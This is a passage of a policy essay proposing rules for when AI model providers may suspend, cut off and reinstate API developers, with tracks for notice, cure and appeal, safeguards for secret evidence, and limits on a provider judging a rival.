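The rule leaves out several things that matter:

- It counts only wrongful losses. If the breach is real, the rule treats the cut-off as costless, although the developer's customers may be innocent. If $20,000 of the $50,000 falls on customers, and their loss counts either way, the cost of a full suspension in the moderate case rises from $40,000 to $44,000.
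- It ignores deterrence. A developer that knows late paperwork never affects its access may stop filing it.
- It ignores error in *h*. If the moderate misuse could really do $1 million of harm a day, the expected harm from waiting would be $200,000, and the provider should suspend.
- It handles catastrophic tails badly, meaning very unlikely but enormous harms. A one-in-a-thousand daily chance of a $1 billion disaster adds $1 million to *h*, but nobody may be able to tell whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million. An average also doesn't reflect the fact that some disasters are impossible to recover from.

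A provider's interests may also lead it to depart from the rule, because victims bear most of the harm when it leaves a hacker online, and the contract usually leaves an innocent developer with the loss from a suspension. Someone outside the dispute therefore needs to be able to check the provider's estimates.

### Research on staged responses

Partial limits work best if the provider prepares them before an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages: preparing, monitoring, acting, and restoring service. They recommend a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering some answers, and a high one for a shutdown. This fits the rule above, because a mild measure harms an innocent developer less and so needs less evidence to justify it.

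In one scenario, people use a model for cyberattacks and political interference. The company brings back an hourly limit on requests for everyone except selected safety-critical customers, and lifts it several months later. But a list of protected customers is useful only if those customers are secure. In another scenario, the company considers exempting trusted customers from a shutdown but decides against it because attackers could break into their accounts.

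The scenarios are invented, so they are good evidence of what a provider could do, but not of how well the measures work.

Later research suggests that companies have only partly adopted these ideas. *Beyond Training* (2026) looks for documented procedures to slow access, suspend a particular customer, retire a model with notice, and shut down a whole platform, and finds that four suppliers partially offer this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one provider for promising to remove a model from the market "as a last resort" without specifying what would trigger removal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for standard playbooks on when to freeze fine-tuning, revoke API access or return to an earlier model, and recommends that companies test them in exercises before relying on them.

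Companies sometimes choose narrow measures. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies responses to real incidents, including one in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed internal data. The company revoked the access token involved and investigated.

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), EU law also lets authorities go beyond fines and withdrawal in some circumstances by asking other companies to block the API through which people reach a system.

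The biggest gap is in the rules for restoring access. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contained a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible, and none fully explained when operation could resume.

### Three tracks

A contract or statute could fill this gap by sorting breaches into three tracks. The deadlines below are suggestions, based partly on existing contracts and bills.

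| | Notice, then cure | Suspension, then cure | Termination, then appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The developer can repair the breach, and waiting does little harm | The decision rule supports acting at once | Strong evidence of deliberate, serious abuse, or repeated breaches |
| Access | Continues, except for the disputed use | Stops only as far as the danger requires | Ends immediately |
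| Notice | Before any other restriction | Within 24 hours of the suspension | With the ban, though some details can wait |
| Deadline | 30 days to cure | Five days to review the suspension, and five days to assess any proof of cure | 30 days to appeal, and 14 days to decide |
| Route back | The developer keeps its access on the same terms | Reinstatement by right once the reviewer accepts the cure | Reinstatement if the appeal succeeds |

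Late paperwork belongs in the first track, as does a missing label, unless the developer left it off to deceive people. A stolen key belongs in the second. The networks of false accounts that copied Claude's answers belong in the third, because their operators had no honest business to bring back into compliance.

Windsurf and Cursor do not fit any track, because neither was in breach. A provider that wants to stop supplying a developer that is not in breach should have to give enough notice for the developer and its customers to switch to another model. Sixty days would be a reasonable minimum where other models are available.

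Reinstatement in the second and third tracks should restore the developer's price, usage limits, unused credit and model version, if the provider still runs that version. The provider should keep any fine-tuned model locked until the time to cure or appeal runs out.

### Notice, proof and repeated cures

A useful notice would tell the developer:

- which rule it has allegedly broken, and through which accounts, keys or kinds of request;
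- when the conduct happened;
- what the provider has restricted;
- what would cure the breach, and what evidence the provider will accept;
- each deadline, and who will review the decision; and
- how to dispute the breach and get its data.

The proof that a breach has been fixed should match the kind of breach. A developer whose key was stolen could show that it has cancelled the key and secured the system that leaked it. If a developer's product helped users write malware, the provider could repeat the requests that got through, along with new variations, and check that the product refuses them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend testing a dangerous model thoroughly before it returns to use, ideally with outside experts, and checking that the repair hasn't caused new problems.

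An employee who played no part in the original decision could review most disputes, as in appeals to a mortgage servicer. There are too many appeals for outside review of every one to be practical, so it could be limited to businesses whose products depend on the model, and to suspensions that last more than 14 days.

The outside reviewer could be modeled on the independent safety boards used in drug trials. O'Brien and colleagues describe how several companies paused Covid-19 trials after a participant became ill. In such cases, the board investigates and can recommend restarting the trial, keeping it stopped, or restarting it slowly with more tests. Regulators then review the recommendation. The outside reviewer could likewise recommend that a suspended developer return with a lower request limit for the first month.

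Government orders need similar terms. Perez proposes that each order state its reasons, expire after a short period unless the government shows again that it is necessary, and name who can certify that the conditions for resuming are met. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would get an answer within five days. The order would stay in force during the reconsideration. The company could also go to court. The bill sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for lifting it.

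The bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, now has a post in the House Democratic leadership and wants Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Adding an expiry date and a route to reinstatement would not weaken the Secretary's power to act in an emergency.

Repeated cures should also be limited. Allowing two cures of the same kind of breach in 12 months would leave room for an honest mistake and a failed first repair. After a third breach, the provider could move the developer to a stricter track. A violation by one of the developer's users should not count if the developer had reasonable safeguards and blocked that user promptly. Otherwise, a developer with a million users would reach the limit much sooner than one with a hundred.

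### Gaming by developers and providers

The first track stops the disputed use as soon as the notice arrives, so a developer can't keep benefiting from a breach until the last day of the cure period. But the developer could get more chances to cure by opening a new account after each breach, so the limit on cures should apply to the business and its owners rather than to each account.

Providers could also abuse the tracks by describing every breach as an emergency or rejecting one proof of cure after another. A provider should therefore have to record its estimates of *p*, *h* and *c* when it suspends a developer. The estimates could be rough, but recording them would make it hard for the provider to invent a better reason later. If the reviewer finds the provider had no reasonable basis for the suspension, the provider should refund fees and pay some of the developer's losses.

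That penalty should not apply to every suspension that turns out to be wrong. In the suspected-attack case above, the developer is innocent four times out of five, yet suspension is still the right decision. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues recommend emergency exceptions in contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service, because a provider that faces a penalty for downtime may restore a dangerous model too early.

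A provider could also accept the cure and then use its right to end the contract without cause. For six months after a cure, the provider should need either a new breach or a reason that applies to all similar customers, such as retiring the model, to end the contract.

### Secret evidence

A provider may need to hide how it caught an abuser, but it can usually still describe the conduct. For example, it could tell a developer that three of its keys sent requests to scan hospital networks on 4 May, without saying how it linked those keys to other accounts.

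The reviewer should see everything, including the method. Anthropic and OpenAI have evidently accepted that outsiders can handle very sensitive information. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Perez reports that Anthropic has committed to the arrangement and OpenAI has followed, though both are acting voluntarily. Those evaluators would assess models, not customers' appeals.

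A reviewer with full access to the evidence may still miss an innocent explanation that only the developer knows. For example, a provider might treat two companies as one abuser because they pay with the same card, when they may just share an owner. The reviewer should therefore be able to question the developer without revealing why, for instance by asking who pays its bills. The provider should also have to disclose the withheld evidence after 30 days unless the reviewer agrees that it still needs to be secret.

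Classified evidence is harder to handle because few reviewers would be allowed to see it. A judge or a reviewer with security clearance could examine it, while the company received the unclassified part and a summary of the rest. The company might still lose because of an error it never had a chance to correct, so secret evidence should support only a short suspension that the government has to keep justifying.

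### A provider that judges its own rival

The decision rule is easiest to abuse when the developer competes with the provider. Suppose a developer's new product would take $300,000 a day in sales from the provider, and the provider thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer has broken its terms. If the provider counts the lost sales as *h*, the expected harm is $60,000 a day. That is more than the $40,000 expected loss from a wrongful suspension in the earlier examples, so the rule would support a cut-off. But the rule should not prevent sales lost to fair competition, and customers may be better off with the new product. When the developer is a rival, *h* should cover only the effects of the breach itself, such as unauthorised copying of the model.

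Even with that restriction, a provider has a reason to overestimate both *p* and *h* for a rival. According to The Next Web, Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, a competing model built in July with SpaceX's AI business, when OpenAI gave it notice. OpenAI's worries could still be valid, and OpenAI pointed out that the terms Elon Musk admitted xAI had violated are similar to xAI's own. An outside reviewer could have read Musk's testimony and judged how much it revealed about Cursor's likely conduct.

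A provider should not have the final decision on an alleged breach by a competitor. It could still impose an immediate limit, such as capping requests or withholding an unreleased model, but an outside reviewer would have to approve the limit within five days. The reviewer could also decide which safeguards would make continued access safe enough, a question OpenAI and SpaceX eventually settled by negotiation.

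The three tracks would not force a provider to help a competitor indefinitely, because the provider could still decide for business reasons to stop supplying rivals. It would have to say so openly, treat similar rivals alike and give them the full notice period, instead of accusing one of them of a breach.
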